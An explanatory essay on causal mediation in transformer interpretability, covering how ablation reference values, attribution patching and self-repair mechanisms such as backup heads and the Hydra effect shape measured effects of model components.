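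The same thing happens in a network if we measure probability. Let "baseball" have a single rival whose logit stays at 0, so that the probability of "baseball" is $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. The four relevant runs are then:

| | Others at clean values | Others at values caused by the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 3$ | logit 3, 95.3% | logit 4.5, 98.9% |
| $A = 0$ | logit 0, 50.0% | logit 1.5, 81.8% |

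The direct effect is a drop of 45.3 percentage points and the indirect effect is a gain of 3.6, which together make a drop of 41.7. The total effect is a drop of only 13.5. They differ because the response of $B$ and $M$ adds 31.8 points when $A$ is missing but only 3.6 when $A$ is present and "baseball" is already close to certain. Pearl defines the indirect effect as the response with $A$ present.

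He also proves an identity that holds whether or not the system is linear:

$$TE(z \to z') = DE(z \to z') - IE(z' \to z).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, starting from the ablated state. In this example, it is the drop from 81.8% to 50.0% when $B$ and $M$ return to their clean values while $A$ stays at 0. Subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect, $-45.3 + 31.8 = -13.5$. In a linear system, the indirect effect of the reverse change has the same size as the original indirect effect and the opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

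The direct and indirect effects can add up even though transformers are far from linear. Whether they do depends on how the output varies with $Z$ and $R$ once both are given. The attention and MLP layers determine $r'$, but that computation can be arbitrarily complicated without affecting whether the effects add up. For a logit with $\sigma$ frozen, the output is a sum of a term in $Z$ and a term in $R$. Recomputing $\sigma$ makes the dependence slightly non-linear, and converting logits to probabilities can make it very non-linear.

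McGrath and colleagues give a different formula for the indirect effect, in which $Z$ keeps its clean value but the other variables take their values from the alternative prompt. Suppose the reference activation for $A$ came from a prompt about a basketball player, on which $A$, $B$ and $M$ all contribute 0 to "baseball". Their formula keeps $A$ at 3 and sets $B$ and $M$ to 0, which gives a logit of 3 and an indirect effect of 0 instead of +1.5. Adding the direct effect gives −3, which is the effect of swapping the whole prompt, not of ablating $A$.

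Pearl's version is the right one for an ablation. The printed formula changes components that come before $Z$, which $Z$ cannot influence, and it has no meaning for a zero ablation, which has no alternative prompt. It also doesn't match the paper's description of the indirect effect as the influence that reaches the output by every route except the direct one. The paper's measurements don't depend on the formula, because they compute compensation from the ablated run.

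### Two names for the same number

Some papers call the result of replacing an activation an indirect effect. The experiment is the same, but these papers treat a different event as the cause.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 and several other language models. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" is 3.1% over 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises this ratio to about 13.1. They define the total effect of the edit as the change in the ratio divided by its original value, which is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

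Next, they ask how much of the effect passes through a given neuron or attention head, which they call a mediator. They run the "nurse" prompt, give the mediator the value it has on the "man" prompt, and let the rest of the network respond. This is an ablation with a reference value from another prompt. In symbols, if $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the edited one and $A(x')$ is the component's activation on $x'$, both readings refer to

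$$Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = A(x'))) - Y(x).$$

The result is a total effect of the change in $A$, because everything after $A$ responds to it. It is also an indirect effect of the edit to the prompt, because the edit can influence the output only through $A$.

Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects are concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144 on sentences where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. If we treat the change to the heads as the cause, the same result describes the total effect of a group of heads.

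Their numbers are on a proportional scale, which differs from the scale of logit effects. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for a single prompt, a change of $d$ in the logit difference becomes $e^d - 1$ on the proportional scale. The effect of 92.6 corresponds to a change of about 4.5 in the logit difference. The conversion doesn't work for averages over prompts. If two prompts have changes of 2 and 5, the proportional effects are 6.4 and 147, with a mean of 77, but the mean change of 3.5 would convert to 32.

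The two vocabularies are easiest to confuse in the phrase "the indirect effect of a head". Suppose again that the reference value of 0 for $A$ in the worked example comes from the basketball prompt. The indirect effect of the prompt edit through $A$ is −1.5, which includes everything $A$ wrote directly to the logits. The indirect effect of $A$ itself is +1.5. The sizes match only because of the numbers in this example.

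"Direct effect" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the effect of changing a component while holding the other components fixed, or the effect of editing the prompt while holding that component fixed, which measures the edit's effect through all paths that bypass the component.

| Runs compared | Component as cause | Prompt edit as cause |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ with $A$ from $x'$, minus $x$ | Total effect of $A$ (the ablation effect) | Indirect effect of $x \to x'$ through $A$ |
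| $x$ with $A$ from $x'$ and all other components held, minus $x$ | Direct effect of $A$ | Effect along paths that go from $A$ straight to the logits |
| $x$ with $A$ kept and the others as they are after the ablation, minus $x$ | Indirect effect of $A$ | Effect along paths that go through $A$ and then a later component |
| $x'$ with $A$ from $x$, minus $x$ | No counterpart | Direct effect of $x \to x'$, bypassing $A$ |
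| $x'$, minus $x$ | No counterpart | Total effect of $x \to x'$ |
| $x'$ with $A$ from $x$, minus $x'$ | Total effect of $A$ in context $x'$ | Indirect effect of $x' \to x$ through $A$ |

Zero and mean ablations have only the component reading, as no single alternative prompt produces those values.

Interpretability researchers call the comparison in the first row noising, because it puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run. They call the one in the last row denoising, because it restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, say that noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) and that denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). They treat the corrupted prompt as the baseline and subtract the noised run from the clean one, so their NIE is the ablation effect with the opposite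 sign.

Pearl uses "natural" differently. He defines the indirect effect with the treatment kept at its baseline value, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that this quantity is the PIE in their terminology. The confusion goes back to epidemiology. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) says that Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are what Robins and Greenland had earlier called the pure direct and total indirect effects. That matches Pearl's direct effect but not his paper's formula for the indirect effect. A reader who finds "NIE" in a paper should therefore check which prompt the researchers ran and which activation they inserted.

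The direct and indirect effects of a prompt edit need not add up to the total effect either. Vig and colleagues found that their sum came close to the total for the ten most influential heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to how small the edit was, since it only swapped "she" for "he". Such a swap changes the activations very little, which limits the interaction between a head and the rest of the network.

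### Estimating total effects from gradients

Measuring total effects one at a time is practical for whole layers. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP outputs at the final position, so replacing each with a single reference value takes 64 extra runs per prompt. The same approach is impractical for neurons because there are too many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

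Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one linear approximation. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the replacement gives a first-order estimate of the total effect:

$$\widehat{TE} = (z' - z)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial Z}\bigg|_{Z=z}.$$

Two forward passes give $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The result estimates the total effect, not the direct effect, because the gradient includes every path from the component to the output. In the worked example, a small increase in $A$ raises the logit by half as much, including the resulting changes in $B$ and $M$. The estimate is $-3 \times 0.5 = -1.5$, which is exact because every rule in the example is linear.

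Real networks are nonlinear between $z$ and $z'$, and attention can be sharply so. An attention head weights each position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector and passing the resulting scores through a softmax. If only one score $s$ varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and replacing a key changes $s$ from 8 to −2, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, so the head almost stops attending to that position. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only about 0.0003, so a linear estimate puts the change at −0.003 instead of −0.88 and makes an important key look irrelevant.

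Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among keys and queries in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. They address this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from there onwards. Doing this for all the keys and queries together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in one effect can be large relative to the total. Suppose the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +2.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 7%, the estimated total is $-3 + 2.996 = -0.004$, one-fiftieth of the true value.

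To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. This disrupts the cancellation, and they average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call this step GradDrop, and the method with both corrections AtP\*. As evidence that cancellation caused the problem, they report the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most. The ratio was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

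GradDrop loses some accuracy as an estimate of the total effect. If $A$, $B$ and $M$ are treated as three layers, the estimate for $A$ is −2.25 with $B$ blocked, −2 with $M$ blocked, and 0 with $A$ blocked. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute values by the number of layers minus one, so $A$ scores $4.25/2 \approx 2.1$. The true size is 1.5, which plain attribution patching estimated exactly. Removing one source of compensation at a time makes a component with compensation look more important than its total effect.

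That is acceptable because they use the estimates to rank the components, then measure the real effects of those near the top. An overestimate wastes one run, while an underestimated component may never get measured. In their tests on Pythia models, attribution patching found the most influential components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, and usually did better still with the attention correction. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. They tested mainly neurons and the parts of attention heads. They also report Neel Nanda's conjecture that the approximation may be worse for whole layers, where the replacement is larger and the network's response can be less linear.

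## How does the choice of reference value change the answer?

A total effect compares two values of a component, and in an ablation the researcher picks one of them. Suppose two researchers ablate the same component on the same prompt, one with reference $r$ and the other with $s$. Their results differ by

$$TE(a \to r) - TE(a \to s) = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(A=r)) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(A=s)).$$

The clean run cancels in the difference between the ablation effects for reference values $r$ and $s$, leaving the total effect of switching the activation from $s$ to $r$. This effect can be large even if the network never produces either value.

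If a component adds 10 points to some logit on every prompt in a dataset, replacing its output with zeros gives an effect of −10. Replacing it with its average output, or with its output on another prompt, gives 0. Both results are correct, because the component raises the logit but doesn't make it differ between prompts.

### The reference values in use

Let $A(x)$ be the component's activation on prompt $x$, and let $X'$ be a random prompt from a dataset, chosen independently of $x$.

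| Ablation | Reference value | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The change when the component writes nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The change when it writes its average output |
| Noise | $A(x+\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | The change when it responds to a blurred version of the prompt |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | The change when it responds to some other prompt |
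| Matched counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | The change when it responds to an edited version of the prompt |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a), M(X))$ | The change under the constant that does the least damage on average |

In noise ablation, $\varepsilon$ is random noise added to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Meng and colleagues added it to the vectors for the subject's name. In matched-counterfactual ablation, $\pi$ is a rule for editing the prompt. For the "John and Mary" sentences, the usual rule replaces the names with other random names. For "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", it changes the last two digits of the first year to "01", so that any two digits make a sensible completion.

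The last row comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson call an ablation "total", in a sense unrelated to total effects, if the reference carries no information about the prompt, as with zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. A matched counterfactual is only a partial ablation because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. This overlap keeps the reference compatible with the rest of the network, but it also means the ablation doesn't remove what the two prompts have in common. Someone also has to devise a suitable edit for every new task.

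Mean and resample ablation also leave some information in place, because they delete only what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of previous characters that are "x". One attention head receives the input but uses only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. Resampling the connection from the input to that head therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys information that the program needs.

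An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the task. When the study tested three automatic search methods based on resample ablation, they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the connections that matter under resampling. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

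Small decisions about the data can also leave information about a prompt in the reference value. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position. When prompts differ in length, only the longest has a token at the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling the later positions. When they zero a component, they leave the first position unchanged, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

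### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation draw on the same dataset, but McGrath and colleagues stress that they are quite different. Mean ablation inserts the average activation. Resample ablation inserts natural activations one at a time and averages their effects:

$$\text{mean: } Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(A=\mathbb{E}[A(X')])) - Y(u), \qquad \text{resample: } \mathbb{E}\big[Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(A=A(X')))\big] - Y(u).$$

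Mean ablation and resample ablation give the same average effect if the output is a linear function of the activation. Suppose instead that $y = a^2$, where $a$ is −1 or +1 with equal chance, so $y = 1$ in every clean run. Mean ablation sets $a$ to its average, 0, which lowers $y$ to 0, a change of −1. Resample ablation replaces $a$ with −1 or +1, so $y$ stays at 1.

Something similar could happen in a transformer if a component wrote +1 after a masculine name and −1 after a feminine one. Two neurons in a later MLP could compute $\max(0,a)$ and $\max(0,-a)$ from the component's output $a$. Their sum would be 1 after either kind of name, signaling that a name is present. Mean ablation would erase this signal, but swapping one name for another would not.

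Even with a linear output, mean ablation and resampling can disagree if the researcher measures a distance instead of a signed change. Suppose $y = a$, where $a$ takes the same two values as before, and the researcher measures the squared difference between the ablated and clean outputs. Mean ablation always gives 1. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The average signed effect is still the same for both methods, and equals −1 on a prompt where $a = 1$.

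McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. If single replacements had a standard deviation of 2 logits on a prompt, the average of 15 would have a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.5$, and halving that error would take 60 replacements. Averaging over the 1,209 prompts in the dataset reduces the error further if each prompt gets its own random replacements, but if all the prompts share the same 15, the error from the choice of those 15 remains.

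The spread of effects across replacements can be informative, because an average effect of −2 could come from 15 replacements with similar effects, or from ten with an effect of −3 and five with no effect. On the Wagner prompt, those five might come from prompts about other baseball players.

### Activations that no input produces

In the example with $a^2$, the average activation was a value that the component never outputs. Zero ablation usually has the same problem. McGrath and colleagues note that zeros are typically outside the normal range of activations unless training included something like dropout, which sets random activations to zero at each step. Later layers can then learn to treat a zero as a missing input. Li and Janson consider training with dropout for this purpose but point out that it also encourages redundancy, so the researcher ends up with a different network that may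 be harder to interpret.

A resampled activation does come from a real prompt, and McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice for that reason. But the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example in which a layer computes

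$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and $h_1 = h_2$ on every natural input, so the first two terms always cancel. One input gives the activation $(1,1,1,1)$ and $y = 1$. Another gives $(3,3,-1,-1)$ and $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input into the first gives $(1,3,1,1)$ and $y = -1$. A researcher might conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, when in natural runs the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

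Unnatural combinations in general are hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking one coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the other from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes aligned with the coordinate axes are the only convex shapes where mixing coordinates in this way never gives a point outside the shape.

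They also measured the problem in language models from the Llama family, using three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it in 100 contexts at four token positions, at every layer.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned directions, called features. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations with the originals.
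- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a change of coordinates in which parts of an activation match the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, then swaps those parts between prompts. They used 1,000 such swaps.

For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They didn't test zero, mean or resample ablation, so we can't infer from these measurements how far those methods move a network from its normal states.

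Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues count it as harmless when it makes no difference to the computation in question. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds an unnatural part $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. The divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the intervention changes only its size. In the matrix example, a claim about what happens inside the multiplication could still be wrong, because the individual products change even though their sum does not.

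They call divergence pernicious when it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In their example, a layer receives a vector of four numbers and passes it to three units, and a positive total means class A. Natural inputs have four possible activations, two for each class:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
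| Class A, $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network classify both B activations as A, which confirms the researcher's hypothesis. But the first one changes class only because unit 3 becomes active, which never happens on a natural input, so that change depends on a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

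As a check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The class then no longer changes, and they conclude that the divergence caused the change. I put less weight on this check, because the nearest mixture is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, the average of the two A activations. Its total is 0, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. The check also removes the effect in the last row of the table, which went through an ordinary unit. Mean ablation would have the same problem here, since the average of class A isn't a member of class A.

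A second danger is a change that doesn't show up in the tests but alters the output in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation gives class A as intended unless a context signal exceeds 0.75, in which case the answer becomes a third class, C. In a natural run, a signal of 0.8 would never produce C. Testing every possible context is infeasible, so the paper recommends reporting the divergence and testing interventions in several contexts.

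They also trained DAS with a penalty for straying from natural activations. A small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy, and in an artificial task lower divergence was associated with better accuracy on new classes. They caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. All their harmful cases are constructed, so the results show that harmful divergence is possible but not how common it is.

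### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson doubt that staying within the normal range is the right goal for internal components. The value of one neuron is almost fully predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that the network has never encountered. They instead distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, which can happen even when the replacement is a natural activation from another prompt. Spoofing may cause the network to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the false information may conflict with what other components contribute.

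They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were missing, the sensible output would be 50% for each label. The loss would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. Inserting the activation from the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

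Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion alone, by estimating the best performance the model could have without the component's information. It sets the component to the same constant on every prompt, chosen to minimise the average loss. No other total ablation can give a lower expected loss. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component is set to $a$ on every prompt. If the reference is random and independent of the prompt, the expected loss is a weighted average of values of $g$, which can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

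In the examples above, when $y = a$ and the loss is squared distance, the best constant is the mean. When $y = a^2$, the best constants are −1 and +1, either of which gives zero loss. For the component that always adds 10 points, the best constant is its usual output, so optimal ablation also gives no effect.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the "John and Mary" task. They measured the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

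| Reference | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this reference (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Matched-counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as replacing the activation with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing, since neither zeros nor the constant carries information about the prompt. The method chooses the constant to minimise the loss, so the low losses are not independent evidence for it. The rank correlation is more informative, but it supports the method only if matched counterfactuals are a good guide to importance.

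A second experiment used an optimal constant instead of noise to replace the vectors for the subject's name in factual prompts, then restored clean activations in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The reference value therefore affects how clearly the important layers stand out, even when it is applied to the input and the measured component is elsewhere.

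One limit of optimal ablation is that its constant depends on the set of prompts used to choose it. If the set contained only the Wagner prompt, each component's natural activation would be optimal, so every effect would be zero. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a component may normally convey such exact information that no constant can represent "unknown", so some spoofing remains. When many components are ablated at once, the optimised constants may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

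Later work has adopted the method only in part. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains a constant for each component and uses it when searching for circuits. But it trains the constant to minimise the loss on the task's text, not the distance from the intact model's predictions. If a component makes the model worse at the task, replacing it with this constant can make the ablated model outperform the intact one. That can't happen under Li and Janson's measure, where the intact model has a loss of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation among the alternatives and calls zero an arbitrary value, but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation to check them.

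### When the conclusion changes

The differences can be large enough to reverse a finding. To test a proposed circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's logit difference remains. The best-known circuit, for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, scored 87% when its discoverers used mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test, resampling whole components gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections, so that only some later components receive the reference value, gave much higher scores. Some combinations scored above 100% or below 0%, which Miller and colleagues say would have given the discoverers much less confidence in the circuit.

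The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. This makes sense because the mean of one prompt is a resampled activation, and the mean of a few prompts still contains much of their particular content, so mean ablation with seven examples is a slightly different intervention from mean ablation with a hundred.

These tests ablate many components at once, which probably makes the choice of reference matter more than it does for one component. Results in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) are consistent with this. Its circuits use activations from a corrupted prompt as references. With mean ablation instead, two circuits for a task about Python docstrings, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that scored well under other references generally kept most of the network's connections, which leaves fewer to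 ablate.

The choice of reference value can also reverse the sign of a single component's effect. In 2026, an independent experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing attention head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The zeroing result alone had suggested a simple circuit in which one head drives one feature. The experimenter cautions that the effect sizes come from one run on one layer of one model, and did not try resample ablation.

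Replacing the head's natural output with its mean changes the feature by +7 points, so by the identity at the start of this section, going from the mean to zero must change it by −64. The head's variation between prompts therefore doesn't keep the feature active on average. The head's mean output might, or the feature might drop because zeros disrupt the network. The experimenter favours the second explanation, but the two measurements fit both.

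### Is there a correct reference value?

One response to these disagreements is that a clear enough question determines which ablation to use. Zero ablation suits the question of what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch. For a question about typical behaviour over a population, the right method is to average the effects of resampled activations. Mean ablation approximates that average with less compute, and the approximation works when the later layers are nearly linear. Li and Janson argue similarly that optimal ablation is the unique answer to their question about the best possible performance.

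Miller and colleagues agree that the ablation partly defines the task. On their account, researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the "John and Mary" circuit to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and with means if they take that decision as given. But Miller and colleagues think some choices often have no clearly correct answer. Li and Janson make a similar concession about importance. It combines many causal effects into one number, and they say there may be no rigorous way to show that one combination is right.

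I think the first view is right about the formula, but it leaves open which population to resample from. On the Wagner prompt, a researcher could resample layer 18 from prompts about other baseball players, about athletes in any sport, or about anything in the dataset. If the layer's output conveys the sport, the effect should be near zero with other baseball players and larger with athletes in any sport. Resampling from the whole dataset may also disrupt the information that the prompt is about sport at all. A researcher who wants to know how the model distinguishes baseball from other sports has a reason to resample from athletes in any sport, but that reason comes from the research question rather than from the network or the prompt.

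## Why can a component that matters have a total effect near zero?

A component can add several points to a logit in the clean run and still have a total effect of zero, because later components change when it is missing. McGrath and colleagues show two ways this can happen, using a model small enough to write on one line. A component $x$ copies the context, so $x = u$ in the clean run. A later component computes $f(x,u)$, and the output is the sum

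$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

A researcher then sets $x$ to 0. Two simple choices of $f$ leave $y$ exactly where it was:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

With $u = 3$, the numbers are:

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ in the clean run | 3 | 3 |
| $f$ in the clean run | −3 | 0 |
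| $y$ in the clean run | 0 | 3 |
| $f$ after $x$ is set to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $y$ after $x$ is set to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct effect ($f$ held at its clean value) | −3 | −3 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

Under erasure, the later component was already cancelling $x$ before the ablation, so nothing that $x$ wrote reached the output. Under self-repair, $x$ supplied the whole output, and the later component did nothing until the researcher ablated $x$. It seems that $x$ matters under self-repair, but it is doubtful that it does under erasure. Yet in both cases the direct effect is −3 and the total effect is 0, so the compensation is +3. To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher has to look at the clean run, where $f$ is −3 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

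The self-repair rule is also abrupt. If the researcher sets $x$ to 2 instead of 0, $f$ jumps to 3 and the output overshoots to 5. A gentler rule, $f = u - x$, keeps the output at 3 whatever $x$ is. Under both this rule and the erasure rule, $f$ rises by 1 for every 1 that $x$ falls, and the rules differ only in the level at which $f$ starts.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known example of self-repair in a language model. The paper studied how GPT-2 small completes the "John and Mary" sentences, a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time,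 with an average difference of 3.56.

They explained most of this behaviour with 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to stop later heads from attending to "John". At the end of the sentence, heads called name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues changed each head's output only along paths to the logits that pass through no other attention head. They let the MLPs respond, so this effect is slightly broader than a direct effect, which holds every other component fixed. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 helped the right name most, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attended to the right name but lowered its logit, so Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers.

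When they ablated the name movers, using mean activations from sentences with three unrelated names, several heads that had not been copying the name to the output unexpectedly started to do so. They called these heads backup name movers, and pointed out that a complete mechanism is hard to find because ablating some components reveals a different structure from the one the model used before.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later measured how much each head compensates on this task. They ablated the three name movers and recorded every downstream head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. Head $c$'s share of the compensation is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

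$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where $x_c$ is the contribution before the ablation and $y_c$ the contribution after it. The two negative name movers together accounted for 39%.

In their explanation, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes room for "war". On the store sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary". Without the name movers, it has much less to suppress. This is the same erasure as in the toy model, but partial.

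The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative contribution in the clean run and begin to help only after the ablation, so they are closer to the self-repair column of the table. McDougall and colleagues found that the two groups use qualitatively different mechanisms. A single ablation in a small model therefore triggers both kinds of compensation, and a researcher who looks only at the logit difference sees only their combined effect.

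### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues found the same problem while trying to automate ablation studies. Their study of Chinchilla 7B showed that compensation also occurs outside GPT-2 and the indirect object identification task.

On each of their 1,209 factual prompts, they compared every attention and MLP layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit after resample ablation of the layer. They had expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation may also break later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

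To find out why ablation did less damage than expected, they ablated one layer at a time and measured every later layer's direct contribution again. In the examples they show, ablating an attention layer caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than in the clean run, while other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Many MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit when the attention layer was raising it, lowered it less after the ablation.

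They then repeated the measurement for all 32 layers and all prompts:

- Ablating early attention layers had large total effects, although these layers have almost no direct effect. Nearly all of their influence passes through later layers.
- Very late layers have hardly any components after them that could respond, so they have a direct effect and little else.
- At intermediate layers, the compensation was close to proportional to the direct contribution that the ablation removed. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

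The 92% describes how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit the network restored. Suppose that ablation removed a direct contribution of 2 on one prompt and 4 on another, and that later layers restored 1 and 2. A straight line would explain all of the variance, even though only half of the loss was restored. The slope of the line measures the restored share, and McGrath and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every layer after layer 13. They estimate that compensation restores about 70% of the loss at the middle layers, where it is strongest. A layer that contributes 3 points directly would then have a total effect of roughly −0.9, which is small enough for a researcher to overlook.

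The mix of mechanisms changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated relatively early layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. They credit the Hydra effect with the 92%, but by their own breakdown that figure is mostly evidence of erasure. The evidence for one attention layer replacing another is strongest in the individual examples and at earlier layers.

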